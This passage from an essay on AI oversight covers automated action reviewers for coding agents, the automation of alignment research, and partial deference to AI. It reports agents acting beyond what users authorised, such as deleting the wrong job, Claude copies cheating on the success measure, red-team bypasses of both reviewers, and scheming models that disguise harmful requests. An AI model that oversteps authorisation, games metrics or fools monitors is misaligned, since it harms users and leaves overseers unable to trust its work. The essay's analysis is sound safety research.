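| OpenAI's Auto-review | 99.1% | 9.7% (synthetic cases of an overeager agent) | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

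Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone misses 6.6% of these cases but blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses for far fewer interruptions. OpenAI's 0.9% is an accurate false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve every one of those requests, and the tester study gives some reason to doubt that they were.

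The reviewer mainly has to judge what the user has authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds a job with a similar name and tries to delete it. Recognising a deletion is easy, but the reviewer also has to decide whether the user meant that job. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

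That is a fairly broad judgement about what people mean, but narrower than the one the employee has to make. If the company clearly orders a migration to a supplier that is about to go bankrupt, the reviewer has no reason to object, because the user authorised it. When approval is automated, a model decides whether the job is authorised, but whoever wrote the request still has to decide whether it is a good idea.

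Splitting the work among agents makes authorisation harder to judge. A worker gets its instructions from the orchestrator, so a reviewer who sees only that worker would take everything the orchestrator asks for as the user's wish. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. It also checks the worker's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator, but this second check only adds a warning.

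People still decide some of the cases that the reviewer refuses. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At that rate, 1,000 agents would produce 30 decisions an hour, or one every two minutes, which one person could just about manage. But nobody asks that person about a dangerous action the reviewer has approved, so preventing those harms now depends on trusting the reviewer. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of those, 1,000 agents would get a dangerous action approved about once every eight hours.

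Red teams have found ways past both reviewers, and neither developer presents its product as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since it could make harmful requests look benign or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company's migration is such a change, so its employee would still review it, but with fewer trivial prompts to wear down their attention.

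### Handing over the safety research

AI developers also have to find out whether their next model is safe, and they may hand much of that work to AI too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people don't have to solve the alignment problem alone and should try hard to get AI's help. He thinks they should first aim for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He used to focus instead on how hard it would be for people to work out, without AI's help, how to build an aligned superintelligence, but now considers that the wrong question. Building the AI researcher is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and probably easier, because anyone who could do the second could also do the first, while the reverse may not be true.

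His other reason is speed. If AI accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety research has to wait for people, who are slow and scarce, they are likely to run out of time.

Carlsmith distinguishes this goal from what he calls hand-off, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Automated researchers could do all the work while people read the results and step in when they see a problem, much as experienced users now supervise coding agents.

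An experiment at Anthropic shows how far this can go when a number measures success. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was

performance gap recovered = (trained model's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score).

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Copies of Claude, working for five more days at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 97%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The copies also cheated on the measure in ways nobody had expected. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, so people's judgement now goes into choosing the measure. In a later experiment, Claude trained models to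 do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* still describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

### Trust for one task and trust in general

A developer can trust an AI with some tasks and not others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a range of arrangements. At one end, people treat the AI as a possible enemy and rely on controls. At the other end is full deference, where they use the AI for everything and would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned. In between, they defer to it completely on some tasks and keep control of the rest. Redwood Research expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

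Limited trust is easier to justify because people can test whether it is deserved. Anthropic trusts auto mode's reviewer to judge whether a user authorised an action, mainly to catch agents that are overeager or mistaken. Fifty-two real cases are limited evidence, but they do test that judgement, and Anthropic can collect more. The model's record with shell commands would be no worse if it turned out to be a poor judge of drug trials.

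General trust requires much more. Redwood Research wants an AI that isn't scheming, meaning covertly working against the people who rely on it. Redwood also wants it to make good strategic decisions, do good work on confusing problems where nobody can check the answer, and build successors that are at least as trustworthy. No set of test cases covers all these requirements. An AI that met them would again be a single trusted general agent, even if it ran as thousands of copies with different roles.

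Redwood Research hopes that the first AI to receive this trust won't have to be perfect, because it could improve its own alignment and that of its successors. Given a good start, Redwood tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that such AIs would manage the risks with a small or moderate lead over other developers, such as a month. People would still have to recognise a good start. Redwood also warns that deferring to AIs in a rush would be hugely risky.

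Limited trust depends on somebody noticing when a task falls outside the limits. Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes, for example, helps only users who realise they are making one. PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, so its user might not have thought the advice applied.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

People who supervise automated safety research must be able to tell good research from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this supervision could fail badly even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on today's models implies about a more capable model.

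Training makes this worse, because an AI that learns from reviewers' feedback learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, eight obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. Reviewers find nine of these and miss 17. The research has improved, but the errors they find have fallen by 88% and the errors they miss by only 35%, so the work looks much more reliable than it is.

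In most fields, later experiments would expose the remaining errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer can't safely deploy a possibly misaligned AI to see what happens. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that revenue and chip production eventually show whether research on AI capabilities has worked, while alignment depends on "potentially faulty human judgement". The volume of research may also overwhelm reviewers, as Lermen expects of automated research generally in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*.

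Checking is often easier than doing when there is something definite to check, such as the number of records in a copied database. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. People have a good record of evaluating work that they can check by experiment or mathematics, and much alignment research can be tested by experiment. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as inventing new threat models, where people can check an argument only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce its recent results with the help of an AI that has never seen them. If they succeed, the method lets people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

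He also argues that people can judge research by who produced it as well as by reading it, just as a detective might believe a detailed alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented it. Evidence that an AI is honestly trying to do good research would make its work easier to accept. But that evidence is itself a reason to trust the AI, and the detective's reasoning fails if the suspect is clever enough to invent any alibi.

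People can check a single experiment with a clear result fairly well. The final assessment is harder to check because it combines many results into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Carlsmith accepts that making this assessment is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues consider it hard to supervise, because the studies may share assumptions, methods and even the model that carried them out. The assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if every study is correct.

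One proposed remedy is to split the assessment into questions small enough for people to check with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing methods of this kind have no good way to account for how the answers are connected. A reviewer could confirm every answer and still be far too confident about the model, unless somebody understood how the evidence fitted together.
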